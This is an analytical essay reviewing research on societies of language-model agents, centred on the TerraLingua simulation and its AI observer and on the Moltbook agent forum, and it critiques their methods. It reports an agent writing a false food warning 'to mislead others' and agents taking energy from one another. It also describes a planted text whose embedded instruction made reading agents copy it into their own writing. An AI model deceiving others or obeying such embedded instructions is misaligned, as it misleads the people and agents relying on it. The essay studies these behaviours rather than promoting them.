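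The objection weakens the claim that agreement arose spontaneously. A model that has learned from text that matching is rewarded, and that repeating a success is sensible, already has most of what it needs to reach agreement. But Barrie and Törnberg's test shows only that the models can recognise the game when asked, not that they use this knowledge when they play. Lowe and colleagues found the same gap between signalling and listening. The objection doesn't apply to Toquebiau and colleagues' networks, which reached shared conventions without training on human language.

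The group bias is harder to attribute to the models' training data. It differs between models, and it appears even with random strings of letters and digits, which are unlikely to have any associations. Fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions, isn't responsible either. A version of Llama 3.1 without it had no initial preference between two such strings, but chose one 63 per cent of the time after a single game. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to agents responding unevenly to histories that were identical except that the two options were swapped, but did not establish why they do so.

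## A simulated society studied with the methods of anthropology

*TerraLingua*, a March 2026 study by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses anthropologists' methods to examine a simulated world in which language-model agents look for food, have offspring, die, and leave texts for others to read. In a naming game, agents can only choose a letter, so investigators know in advance what to measure. The agents in *TerraLingua* live alongside one another for thousands of steps and write whatever they like, so investigators start without knowing which habits will matter, as anthropologists usually do. A separate language model, which the team calls the AI Anthropologist, read the logs and described the society. It reported shared memory, norms and long traditions of writing, but it reported some of these even when agents could not read one another's texts.

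### What anthropologists lend

In ethnography, anthropologists spend a long time with the members of a society, talk to informants, record genealogies, map the area and keep a diary. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, argues that these techniques matter less than the kind of account they lead to, which he calls thick description. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

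In Ryle's example, one boy's eyelid twitches, another boy winks as a secret signal to a friend, and a third imitates the wink to mock it. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description reports only that movement. A thick description also covers what the movement meant to the people involved, which depends on a code they share.

Geertz adds a case from his field notes, set in the highlands of Morocco in 1912. Robbers attacked a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his guests. Under a traditional trade pact, the robbers' tribe owed him compensation, so he went to them with an armed party from a friendly tribe and came home with 500 sheep. The French soldiers who controlled the area didn't believe his story, took him for a spy, imprisoned him and kept the sheep. The Jewish, Berber and French participants each understood the same events differently. An ethnographer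 who hears such a story has to interpret people who were themselves interpreting one another, so Geertz calls ethnographers' data "our own constructions of other people's constructions".

An observer's categories may also differ from the members' own. Some anthropologists tried to write down the rules a person would have to follow to pass as a member of a society. Geertz notes that this led to endless debate about whether the rules described what members really thought or were only a clever simulation that gave the same results. Braitenberg's vehicles raise the same difficulty, since many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

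Researchers who want to compare many cases code their notes, because diaries aren't uniform enough. They choose a list of tags, write down when each one applies, and check that different people apply them in the same way. Geertz distrusted this kind of reduction. Cultural Studies Now (2017) quotes his view that cultural analysis is "intrinsically incomplete", and that turning culture into traits and counting them is a way to escape that incompleteness. TerraLingua's observer both counts tags and writes short interpretations.

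Researchers have usually observed AI societies only briefly. Shaastra reports that Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents built at Stanford in 2023, ran for 48 hours, though another project, AI Village, had reached 435 days. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* relays the argument that people need to study groups of agents over long periods and in rich settings to understand how they will behave in real workplaces. In TerraLingua, agents die after at most 100 steps and a run can last 3,000, so a population that survives a full-length run lasts many times longer than any agent in it.

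### A world with hunger, death and writing

Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. The edges join, so an agent leaving one side re-enters on the other. An agent begins with 50 units of energy and loses one at every step. It regains energy by stepping onto food, and dies if it runs out of energy or reaches the end of its lifespan. An agent can produce a child, which uses 50 units of its energy plus any it gives the child.

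At each step, an agent's prompt describes what is nearby, any messages from neighbours, and a note of up to 250 tokens (words or word fragments) that the agent wrote to itself one step earlier. The agent then picks one action. It can move, give energy to a neighbour or take it, reproduce, or write, change, carry or destroy an artifact, which is a named text. It can also broadcast a message without using energy. An agent can read an artifact only if it is carrying it or standing in the same cell. Artifacts can last forever, so an agent can read advice from an agent that died a thousand steps earlier.

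All the agents run on the same model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its weights never change, so anything the society accumulates has to be in the artifacts, the messages or the agents' notes. The agents differ from birth in their personality traits, such as openness, honesty and dominance, which the prompt gives as numbers between −1 and 1. Offspring inherit their parent's numbers with random changes. The prompt sets no goal, but suggests that agents might "explore, survive, cooperate, compete, fight" or uncover the world's hidden mechanics.

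Cognizant AI Lab later wrote that nobody had programmed the agents' manifestos and power struggles. No rule called for them, but the prompt did suggest fighting, and it told some agents that they were controlling and liked to lead. Cognizant AI Lab's *TerraLingua Is Now Open* (2026) describes one run in which an agent declared at step 0, "This is my territory; all others must obey". No society existed yet, so this decree can only have come from the model and its prompt. Later events are better evidence of social change. Two rivals claimed authority within five steps, and by step 29 their opponents had founded a "peace alliance" with a written charter. The factions overwrote one another's claims on a single marker 31 times, while hardly anyone ate or reproduced for about 70 steps.

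### How the AI Anthropologist works

Two Claude models from Anthropic serve as the observer. Sonnet 4.5 analyzes the agents and groups and scores the artifacts' novelty, while Haiku 4.5 sorts the artifacts and traces their descent. Both work only from the logs, afterward, so the agents cannot react to them or learn to suit their judgments. The team wrote the tags and instructions based on early runs, then left them unchanged.

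The observer model reads the log of one agent's life and tags single events, such as a killing or an exchange; behaviours that last several steps, such as foraging or altruism; and "emergent" patterns, such as specialisation or record keeping. For each event or behaviour, it gives the steps involved, a confidence from 0 to 10 and an exact quotation. It then checks each tag against the log again and passes, revises or rejects it.

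**Groups.** To find communities, software builds a graph in which each pair of agents has a tie. Every interaction adds a fixed amount to the tie:

| Interaction | Amount |
|---|---|
| Seeing each other | 0.1 |
| Sending a message | 0.5 |
| Giving energy | 1 |
| Taking energy | −1 |
| Exchanging an artifact | 5 |
| Being parent and child | 10 |

An algorithm then divides the graph into communities by having each agent repeatedly adopt labels common among the agents it has ties with. It ignores minus signs on ties, so a thief and its frequent victim count as closely tied. The graph covers the whole run, so a community can include agents that never lived at the same time. The observer tags each community's combined log as it does an individual's, using tags such as coalition, hierarchy and collective memory.

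**Artifacts.** The observer scores each new text's novelty from 0 to 5 by comparing it with all earlier texts in the run. It does this five times, and the team averages the scores. The observer also builds a family tree of artifacts. For each new text, it receives the author's reasoning, surroundings, messages and notes at the time of writing, along with a list of earlier artifacts. It then names any that the new text reuses or was inspired by, and gives each link a confidence from 0 to 1. When measuring depth, the team keeps only links with a confidence of at least 0.7. These links are a model's judgements about influence, unlike Avida's records of which program copied which.

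One tree begins with notes about agents' first meetings and offers to collaborate. These lead to joint project ideas, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy, and finally to a master plan that also draws on separate maps of food. A text's depth is the length of the longest chain from it back to a text with no ancestor.

### What happened in the eight conditions

The team ran each of eight conditions five times. In the main one, food was scarce and writing was free. The table gives averages for this condition and five others:

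| Condition | What was different | Steps survived | Artifacts per agent | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Nothing (main condition) | 1,671 | 5.31 | 175 |
| Long Memory | Agents saw their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.84 | 200 |
| No Motivation | Prompt gave only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.33 | 152 |
| Creative | Prompt urged agents to create | 108 | 9.62 | Not stated |
| Inert | Agents could write but not read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 | 51 |
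| Abundance | Plentiful food, last 20 steps visible | 419 | 3.70 | 102 |

In the two remaining conditions, agents had no personality traits or paid 10 units of energy for each artifact.

The Creative result is the easiest to explain because these agents neglected food and rarely reproduced, though they wrote almost twice as much as those in Core. Their population lasted 108 steps, only 8 more than the maximum lifespan of a single agent.

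*TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates only when hunger, memory, motivation and access to artifacts are in balance, and that Core came closest to this. It also concludes that a longer memory did not help. The depth figures don't fit this well, because Long Memory produced the deepest family trees in less than half the time. The paper's main comparison hides this by dividing every depth by the greatest depth in the same run, though the absolute figures are in an appendix. With five runs each, the gap between 175 and 200 may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that longer memory prevented agents from building on earlier texts. Abundance is also hard to interpret, because it changed both the food supply and the memory. The fair comparison is with Long Memory, whose populations lasted longer on less food.

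Novelty scores depend on how much a society has already written. A text that only said "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it appeared at step 0, before anything else had been written. Suppose two societies each have 20 original ideas, but one writes 2,000 texts and the other 10,000. Original texts make up 1 per cent of the smaller collection and 0.2 per cent of the larger. The observer found high novelty in 0.12 per cent of Inert's artifacts, the lowest figure the paper gives, compared with 0.21 per cent in Core. The team attributes this to agents being unable to build on what others had written. That may be right, but Inert's populations also produced a very large number of texts, which would lower the share anyway.

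The team also measured the artifacts' complexity without relying on the observer. The score combined the rarity of their words, their compressed size, how hard they were for another language model to predict, and how deeply their sentences nested. Creative scored 0.73, Core 0.68 and Inert 0.60. This supports the view that readable artifacts led to more elaborate ones, but longer texts generally have a larger compressed size, so length may explain part of the difference.

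### Memory and descent without shared texts

A complete control condition would make culture impossible, so any culture the observer reported would be its error. The Inert condition is only a partial control, because it stops agents from reading artifacts but leaves them their messages and notes.

The observer still reported collective memory there at an average rate of 0.547 tags per community, the lowest of any condition. Some of Inert's communities may really have had a collective memory, because the tag's definition includes shared information that groups store in messages or in how they arrange themselves in space, as well as in artifacts. For example, an old agent could tell a young one where food tends to grow, and the young one could repeat it to its own offspring. We can't tell from the tag count which reports reflect cases like this and which are mistakes.

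The greatest depth in Inert averaged 51, a little under a third of Core's, even though its populations lived about a third longer. Three things could produce such a chain:

- An agent may build on its own earlier texts. Its notes survive from step to step, so an agent that has just written the entry for day 11 of a journal can go on to day 12 without seeing the first entry again.
- An agent may hear about a text in a message and write something similar.
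- Two agents may write similar texts independently, because they run on the same model in similar circumstances, and the observer may mistake the resemblance for descent.

The chain would be cultural only if it ran through messages, because an agent that extends its own journal passes nothing on to others. Each agent takes one action per step for at most 100 steps, so a single agent could in principle write a chain of 51 texts. A chain of 175 needs at least two agents, but its depth alone doesn't show how many more, if any, took part. A better measure would count how often a chain passes from one author to another.

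The team released its full dataset, so others could check whether neighbouring texts in these chains have the same author, and whether the later author had received a message that mentioned the earlier text. They could also measure how often the observer mistakes resemblance for descent by giving it candidate ancestors from a different run, where descent is impossible, and counting the links it still reports with high confidence. The paper does not report such a test.

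Some of Inert's other results may come partly from how the team built the graph. The observer found an average of 16.6 communities in Inert, the most of any condition, and the team concludes that shared artifacts hold larger groups together. But exchanging an artifact adds 5 to the strength of a tie, as much as ten messages, and agents in Inert could not exchange artifacts. Their graph would therefore have had weaker ties even if the agents had been just as sociable as those in other conditions.

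Inert also had the highest rate of cultural norms, 0.63 per community. The team infers that norms could spread by speech but didn't last, so groups had to keep forming new ones. But a low rate would also have fitted the theory, because it could be read as a sign that norms need written records. Showing that Inert's norms were short-lived would require measuring how long each one lasted.

The best-supported difference comes from the action logs and doesn't depend on the observer. Agents in Inert took energy from one another far more often than agents in any other condition. Even here, the cause is uncertain, because hiding the artifacts also shortened the agents' prompts. The team suggests that these populations lived so long because the demands on the agents were lighter. A follow-up experiment could show agents scrambled texts of the original length, which would remove the meaning without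 shortening the prompts.

### Communities that follow the weights

The team chose the graph's weights by hand, according to how socially important it thought each interaction was. Two unrelated agents that see each other 20 times and exchange 12 messages have a tie of 20 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.5 = 8, while a parent and child that separate immediately after the birth already have a tie of 10. The communities may therefore reflect family ties more than friendships. The graph also uses only the observers' idea of closeness, whereas an anthropologist would ask the members whom they regard as their own people. The paper reports no test of whether the communities stay the same when the weights change.

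On average, 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's own community read it, compared with 6 per cent of agents outside. The team takes this as evidence that groups had their own collective memory. However, agents can usually read an artifact only by going to where it is, and agents in the same place also see one another, talk and raise offspring. The graph counts all of this as community ties, and exchanging an artifact adds to the tie directly. A gap in readership would therefore appear even if agents had no preference for their group's texts and simply read whatever they came across.

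A useful test would compare agents that passed equally close to an artifact, to see whether those in the artifact's community were more likely to pick it up, change it or follow it. The logs contain the positions needed for this.

### A warning, a theft and a silence

An agent in TerraLingua created an artifact named FoodWarning1, which warned other agents that the southern area had little food. In its reasoning, the agent said it wrote the notice "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse" and leave itself a clear path. This is close to Ryle's wink, since an honest agent could have written the same words to be helpful.

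Taking energy is just as ambiguous. In one exchange, an agent took energy from its neighbour, and the neighbour took some back and called it self-defence. In another community, agents took energy from a troublemaker and announced that this was "to discourage disruption". An action log records all of these as the same act, and each subtracts 1 from the tie between the two agents in the graph. A thick description would distinguish theft, self-defence and punishment, and a model that reads the surrounding messages has a reasonable chance of telling them apart.

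The observer's instructions make some of this difficult, however. When it tags an agent's life, it receives the agent's actions, messages and notes, but its instructions don't mention the agent's reasoning. It would therefore recognise FoodWarning1 as a lie only if the agent that wrote it had admitted this in a note or if the log showed food in the south. The observer must also drop any tag it can't support with an exact quotation from a message or an artifact. One agent in the paper's appendix takes 20 units from a neighbour without sending a message. If the observer follows its instructions, it may never tag a silent theft like this, but it can easily find quotations to support tags for a friendly agent that announces each gift.

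The team reports that aggression and deception were rare, and attributes this to the cooperative manner that companies train into language models. That is plausible, but the quotation rule would also make hostile acts look rarer than they were. The counts of energy taken and given would be better evidence than the tags.

### Checking the observer

The stricter rules apply only to events and behaviours. The "emergent" tags, which include collective memory, cultural norms, division of labour and institutionalisation, require only a one-sentence comment, and the audit instructions don't cover them. These tags therefore get the least checking, even though the paper's largest claims depend on them. The same model also does the audit, so it may well repeat its own misunderstandings.

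The paper says that the team compared the AI Anthropologist's analyses with human assessments, but neither its results section nor its appendices report how that comparison turned out. Content analysts usually measure agreement between two coders with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a person and a model each tag 90 per cent of agents as cooperative and agree on 84 per cent of all agents. Two coders who assigned the tag at random at this rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.11, which is very poor. In a society where nearly everyone communicates and plans, high raw agreement would mean little. Even for code edits, which are probably easier to classify than norms, Pelleriti's team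 found that a model's labels often differed from a person's.

Kotiga (2026), a cultural researcher, recalls that in her own work language models' answers at first seemed "surprisingly complete", and that she did not always notice their mistakes. The AI Anthropologist's interpretations can give the same impression. In one case that Cognizant AI Lab describes, two agents made 13 transfers of energy, totaling 74 units. The AI Anthropologist wrote that this "sustained both parties beyond what either could achieve alone". But transfers create no energy, so they did not increase the pair's total. They could still have helped if each agent gave energy when the other was about to starve, but someone would have to check this against the log.

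### An observer that has read the same books

The agents and the observer come from different companies, but both learned from human writing, which includes many constitutions. The agents draw on these when they write a constitution, and the observer draws on them when it recognises one. Neither the writing nor the recognition shows that the text governed anything in the grid.

One artifact in TerraLingua described an "Energy Sharing Hub" that agents could activate to transfer 10 units of energy. The observer scored it 4 for novelty, but it could not have worked, because artifacts in this world are only text and cannot move energy. An agent might have believed the description and been wrong about how its world works, or it might have treated the hub as a meeting place and found it useful. We can only tell which happened by looking at what agents did after reading it.

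The observer skips that step when it sorts artifacts into four categories: information, coordination, institutions and governance. The paper says the observer identified institutions by their persistence and their effect on many agents. But the sorting prompt gives the model only an artifact's name and content, and tells it to choose the higher category when in doubt. So a "collaboration wiki" that nobody opened would go into the same category as one that a whole community relied on.

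A human ethnographer often learns most from what puzzles her, because it shows where her categories differ from those of the people she studies. A model trained on the same writing as the agents it studies will seldom be puzzled by them. The AI Anthropologist wrote that one group's system of texts resembled "academic publication and citation". The comparison may be apt, but the observer would probably have found some human parallel whatever the agents had done.

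To find out how much the observer relies on familiar words, investigators could replace every message and artifact with meaningless codes, keep the movements and transfers of energy, and see which social patterns the observer still finds. They could also combine logs from agents in separate runs and present them to the observer as one community. Because these agents never met, any coalition or division of labour it reported would be an error. Unlike Inert, this second test would be a complete control for claims about groups.

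### Rerunning, copying and altering a society

Investigators of an AI society can return it to an earlier point, change one event and see what happens. Geertz could not do this with Morocco in 1912 to learn what would have happened if the French soldiers had spoken to Cohen's allies first. In one run of TerraLingua, the AI Anthropologist identified "a cascading moral panic". An agent wrote a warning at step 0 that unknown dangers might be present, and agents rewrote and strengthened it until, by step 35, it read "ALL FOOD AREAS ARE FATAL". They gave one another energy to spread the warning, and the population starved although food was plentiful.

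Rerunning the world could test that causal claim. An investigator could repeat the run many times with the warning deleted at step 0, and many times with it left in place. If the populations starve equally often either way, the warning did not cause the starvation. The phrase "moral panic" also leaves open whether the agents believed the warning, and their reasoning would help answer that. FoodWarning1 shows that an agent can write a warning it knows to be false.

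Researchers can also swap the members of a simulated society. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Emergence AI ran five simulations of a society called Emergence World, each planned to last 15 days. Four used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The society run by Claude was largely stable and democratic and had no crime, while the one run by Grok had 183 crimes and died out within four days. Each model had only one run, so it is unclear how much of this difference was due to chance. In TerraLingua, even runs under the same conditions turned out differently.

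After Cognizant AI Lab opened TerraLingua to the public in July 2026, it planted a text there, which the lab's *One Week Inside TerraLingua* (2026) describes as a satirical scripture with six commandments about search rankings. Only eight agents read the original, but later generations expanded it into more than 2,550 numbered practices. A faction of 675 "Destroyers" then removed 98.6 per cent of them. One surviving passage was an instruction to tell the truth, show your work and respect consent. The episode shows that a text few agents read can have a large effect. It doesn't show that the scripture gave the agents their ethics, because language models often write about truth and consent anyway, and there was no parallel world without the scripture for comparison.

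Another text in the public world contained an instruction for every agent that read it to copy it into whatever the agent wrote. It spread to 587 artifacts by 128 agents in seven family lines. Descent is easier to establish here than in most of TerraLingua's family trees, because anyone can search for the copied wording and see who had read it before.

Because the agents' weights are frozen, an investigator could test more directly where the culture is stored. They could put new agents into a copy of an old world, with its artifacts but none of its inhabitants, and compare them with identical agents in an empty world. Any lasting difference between the two populations would come from the artifacts. Anthropologists can't run this test because every adult they study has already grown up in a culture.

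Investigators could also revive the idea of writing down the rules for passing as a member. They could replace one agent with a simple program that follows the rules they inferred, much as Aharonov-Barki's team replaced a neuron with a rule, and see whether the other agents keep trading and talking with it as before. Geertz's objection would still apply, because the program could pass without sharing the members' reasons. But the program would at least fail if the investigators had badly misread the rules.

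The hardest difference to deal with is still the members' familiar language. In the public world, one agent spent its last 42 steps on a theory about its situation and wrote, "We are being observed for how we behave knowing death is certain". An ethnographer who heard this from an informant would suspect that her own presence had prompted it. Here the observer had no contact with the agent, yet the agent was right that people were watching. It may have worked this out from events in its world, or it may have repeated a common idea from human fiction. If new agents in an empty world write the same thing equally often, the society's history had little influence on what the agent wrote.

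## A social network of AI agents studied with the methods of sociology

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. It works much like Reddit, with topical communities called submolts, but its rules let only agents post, comment and vote, while people watch. The agents belong to thousands of people, who can rewrite an agent's instructions or tell it what to post, whereas one research team controlled everything in TerraLingua. Researchers can read the posts but can't see what prompted them, so they have used methods from sociology, which often has to study large groups from the outside. Most of their evidence suggests that agents have little lasting effect on one another, but nobody has established how much of the content came from the owners.

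### How agents took part

Most agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an AI agent working in the background on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents use Moltbook. The owner installs a set of instructions from Moltbook that adds the forum to the agent's "heartbeat", a list of routine tasks. Every 30 minutes, the agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook and follows it, reading the feed and perhaps writing a comment or a post. Other files on the owner's computer set the agent's personality and habits.

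The number of participants depends on what one counts. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), but the security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 human accounts were behind them. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 120,811 agents that posted in the first 40 days, and a total of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. Of the agents that posted or commented at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped before the last two days.

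In March 2026, Meta agreed to buy Moltbook and bring its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs, as Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported. A Meta spokesperson praised the founders' idea of an "always-on directory" for connecting agents, according to Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026). Moltbook is still running, and by its own count it had 2.9 million registered agents in June, about 207,000 of them verified by a human owner.

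### A religion, a secret language and a bot farm

Within days of the launch, people were sharing screenshots in which agents discussed their own consciousness, declared humanity obsolete and apparently invented a private language. Some agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism, based on crustaceans and moulting. Its first post read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Elon Musk called the forum "the very early stages of the singularity".

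In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collects several reasons for doubt. An unsecured database had let people post as any agent they liked. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist. Li also found that four accounts had written 32 per cent of the comments in the first part of the dataset, nearly all on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, so one person probably ran all four with a script. Statistics about the network that week would then partly reflect that script's output.

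### Using posting rhythm to detect human influence

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own schedule from agents that people were prompting. A scheduled agent should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an agent's posts:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap

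If an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours, the standard deviation and the coefficient are both 0. If its gaps are 0.1, 9, 0.5 and 6.4 hours, the mean is still 4 hours, but the gaps differ from it by −3.9, 5, −3.5 and 2.4 hours. The squares of these differences average about 14.6, so the standard deviation is about 3.8 hours and the coefficient is about 0.95.

Li's dataset covered 226,938 posts over 14 days. Of the 55,932 agents in it, 9,838 had posted at least five times, which was the minimum for the test:

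| Coefficient | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Acting on a schedule | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Influenced by people | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The second agent in the example falls in the unclear group. But when a sample is small, statisticians often divide the sum of the squares by one less than the number of gaps. Doing so here would raise the agent's coefficient to 1.10 and move it into the human-influenced group. The classification of agents with only a few posts can therefore depend on the choice of formula.

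Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention. A security breach had temporarily shut Moltbook down, and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, so Li also compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Rhythm of the first agent to post about it | Fell after the shutdown by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
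| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2 |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6 |

Li concluded that people had probably started the first four themes. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Li did not reach a conclusion about the secret languages.

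This evidence is weaker than it looks. No theme started with a clearly regular agent, but only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents were regular, so four agents picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time. The falls after the shutdown are also hard to interpret, because "my human" fell further than three of the four themes that Li attributes to people, even though the platform had suggested that phrase. Language models can also easily write the kind of absurd humour that Li thinks points to a human writer in the Crustafarian post.

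### What the rhythm test can miss

A schedule determines when an agent checks the forum, but the agent doesn't have to post each time. Suppose an agent checks every 30 minutes, with a 10% chance of posting each time. Its coefficient over many posts will be √(1 − 0.1), or about 0.95, the same as in the irregular example, although nobody is prompting it.

Automated agents can be more irregular still. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active near the end of their study and found that 99 had a coefficient of 0.7 or more, most of them well above it. The median gap between these agents' actions was under 4 minutes, and the busiest had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, a pace no person could match by hand. The agents worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, which produces a high coefficient. Irregular timing is therefore not a reliable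 sign of a person, although the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable because Zerhoudi's team included comments and Li counted only posts.

The shutdown also makes the test hard to check. Li treats the shutdown as the main evidence that the test works, because 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But an agent that posted every 4 hours, with twenty gaps of that length and one 44-hour gap from the shutdown, would have a coefficient of about 1.4, which counts as human-influenced. Li describes removing only gaps of less than a second. If the long gaps stayed in, agents that came straight back would tend to look irregular whoever controlled them. Li also contradicts himself, writing elsewhere in the paper that scheduled agents returned before people did.

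A regular rhythm doesn't rule out human influence either. An owner can write "preach Crustafarianism" in an agent's instructions once and leave the agent to post on schedule. The test would classify that agent as autonomous, though a person chose its religion. The test also can't classify the 82 per cent of agents that posted fewer than five times.

*Autoreflection* (2026) uses timing for a narrower purpose. It divides the length of each post or comment by the time since the agent's previous one, which gives a minimum writing speed. A very high speed can show that nobody typed the text in that interval, but a person could still have prompted the agent or prepared the text earlier.

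### What owners contribute

Owners influence their agents even when they don't write individual posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners' files can set an agent's beliefs, tone and topics, and concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous". *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents come to resemble their owners. In that study, 6.8 per cent of agents' names referred to the owner's Twitter handle, and 8.3 per cent of their profiles used phrases such as "my human" or "my creator".

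In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 agent owners and surveyed 53 others. They chose survey participants whose agents wrote unusually distinctive posts. About 53 per cent of those surveyed had given their agent material of their own, and 45 per cent had given it a persona. One owner had supplied theology, slug biology and an invented pseudo-religion, but was still surprised when themes appeared that he had "never explicitly told it". Another started with an agent focused on the cost of food, then broadened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive.

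These accounts cast doubt on a simple division between human and autonomous posts. The pseudo-religion came from a person, but the agent may have developed it in ways he didn't plan. To find out how much each contributed, researchers would need the agent's instructions and its owner's messages as well as its posts. Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted or edited posts. Owners who agree to an interview may also be more involved than most.

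### Groups, networks and agents that ignore each other

Sociologists study properties that belong to a group rather than to any one member, such as reciprocity, the share of links in a network that go both ways. On Moltbook, if agent A comments on B's posts, the link is reciprocated if B also comments on A's. Li found a reciprocity of 1.09 per cent, and Zerhoudi's team, with many more comments, found 3.3 per cent. Both figures are far below the 22 per cent that an earlier study found for users following one another on Twitter.

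However, links in Li's network were reciprocated about 80 times more often than they would have been if agents had chosen whom to comment on at random. The network had 22,620 agents and 68,207 links, about 0.013 per cent of all possible links, so random choice would have led to only about 0.013 per cent of links being reciprocated. The difference doesn't prove that agents were answering one another, because very active agents often meet by chance. A better comparison would shuffle the links while keeping the number of comments each agent made and received. Any reciprocity above the level in the shuffled network would be harder to explain without some kind of mutual response.

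The result also depends on what counts as a link, because two agents can take part in the same discussion without either responding to the other. *Let There Be Claws* therefore analyses two networks, one linking agents that took part in the same discussions and the other recording who commented on whom.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found other signs that agents mostly posted without engaging with one another. In 85.6 per cent of discussions with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4 per cent of authors never commented under their own posts. The median first comment arrived after 55 seconds. A model trained on human debates detected no supporting, opposing or rephrasing relation between 64.6 per cent of comments and the posts they appeared under.

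Yet *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, reports many of the statistical regularities found in human communities. It examines how activity varies between agents, how popularity grows and how discussions branch. These similarities need not contradict the other findings, because very simple processes can produce such patterns, as random copying did for the agents' usernames.

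### Whether agents influence one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence by comparing what an agent wrote before and after it commented on somebody else's post. They turned each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could calculate how similar two posts were. They then calculated:

change = S(20 posts after) − S(20 posts before)

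S is the average similarity between the agent's own posts and the post it commented on. Suppose S rises from 0.30 before the comment to 0.34 after it. The post may have influenced the agent, or everyone may have started discussing the same news. The team therefore repeated the calculation with posts the agent had not commented on, chosen at random from the same day. If the agent's writing had moved just as much towards those posts, the comment would not explain the change.

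The changes centred on zero and largely overlapped with those for random posts. The team also checked whether agents moved towards the style of their own most popular posts. They took ten posts by an agent and measured whether its next ten were more like the best-scoring or the worst-scoring 30 per cent. Shuffling the votes barely changed the results. The team found no lasting leaders, since the few most influential agents changed from day to day.

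These tests could still miss some kinds of influence. Zerhoudi's team found that 53.9 per cent of posts received no upvotes, so in many groups of ten the "best" and "worst" posts may have had nearly the same score. An average over 20 posts can also hide an effect that lasts only one or two. If a popular post influenced everyone who read it, agents would move towards that day's posts in general, so the comparison with random posts would cancel out the effect.

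Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and reached a very different conclusion. They report that agents responded strongly to social rewards, and adopted and enforced particular communities' norms. Both teams could be right if agents adapt to a community only while its posts are in their prompts. The two studies also measured different things, so this explanation would need its own test.

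Language-model agents can influence one another, as they clearly did in the naming games, but the findings from Moltbook suggest that putting many agents in one place isn't enough to make this happen.

### Communities that diverge without anyone changing

A community can develop its own way of writing even if none of its members changes. Suppose a forum has six agents that write about finance and four that write poetry. If the poets leave and four more finance writers join, the forum's writing becomes uniform without any agent changing how it writes.

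Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, think this is mainly what happened on Moltbook. They studied 42 active communities over 18 weeks. The average difference between two communities' vocabularies rose from 0.39 to 0.52, where 0 means they use the same words equally often. Members' posts became significantly more alike in 12 communities and less alike in eight. Among agents active for at least ten weeks, none of those 12 communities still showed significant convergence.

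Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to their chosen community (0.47 on average) than to a random other community (0.34). Agents that wrote more like the rest of their community stayed longer, but only by about two days on average.

Agents' first posts could resemble others in a community because of rapid influence, rather than because the agents chose communities that suited them. An agent can read a community's posts immediately before writing its own, and a language model can imitate text in its prompt at once. Agents' public profiles explained only 5.6 per cent of the variation in this similarity, but the researchers couldn't see the agents' private instructions.

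Zerhoudi and colleagues had found much weaker communities, 92.5 per cent of which contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. The two studies covered different periods, and Li, Han and colleagues selected active communities, so their 42 may not represent the other 8,600 or so.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2010), Shalizi and Thomas proved that observation alone generally can't separate influence from the tendency of similar individuals to gather. Researchers could separate the two experimentally by assigning copies of one agent to communities at random and comparing what they write. Because the copies would have the same instructions and wouldn't have chosen their communities, any lasting difference between them would have to come from the communities.

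### Agents that narrow over time

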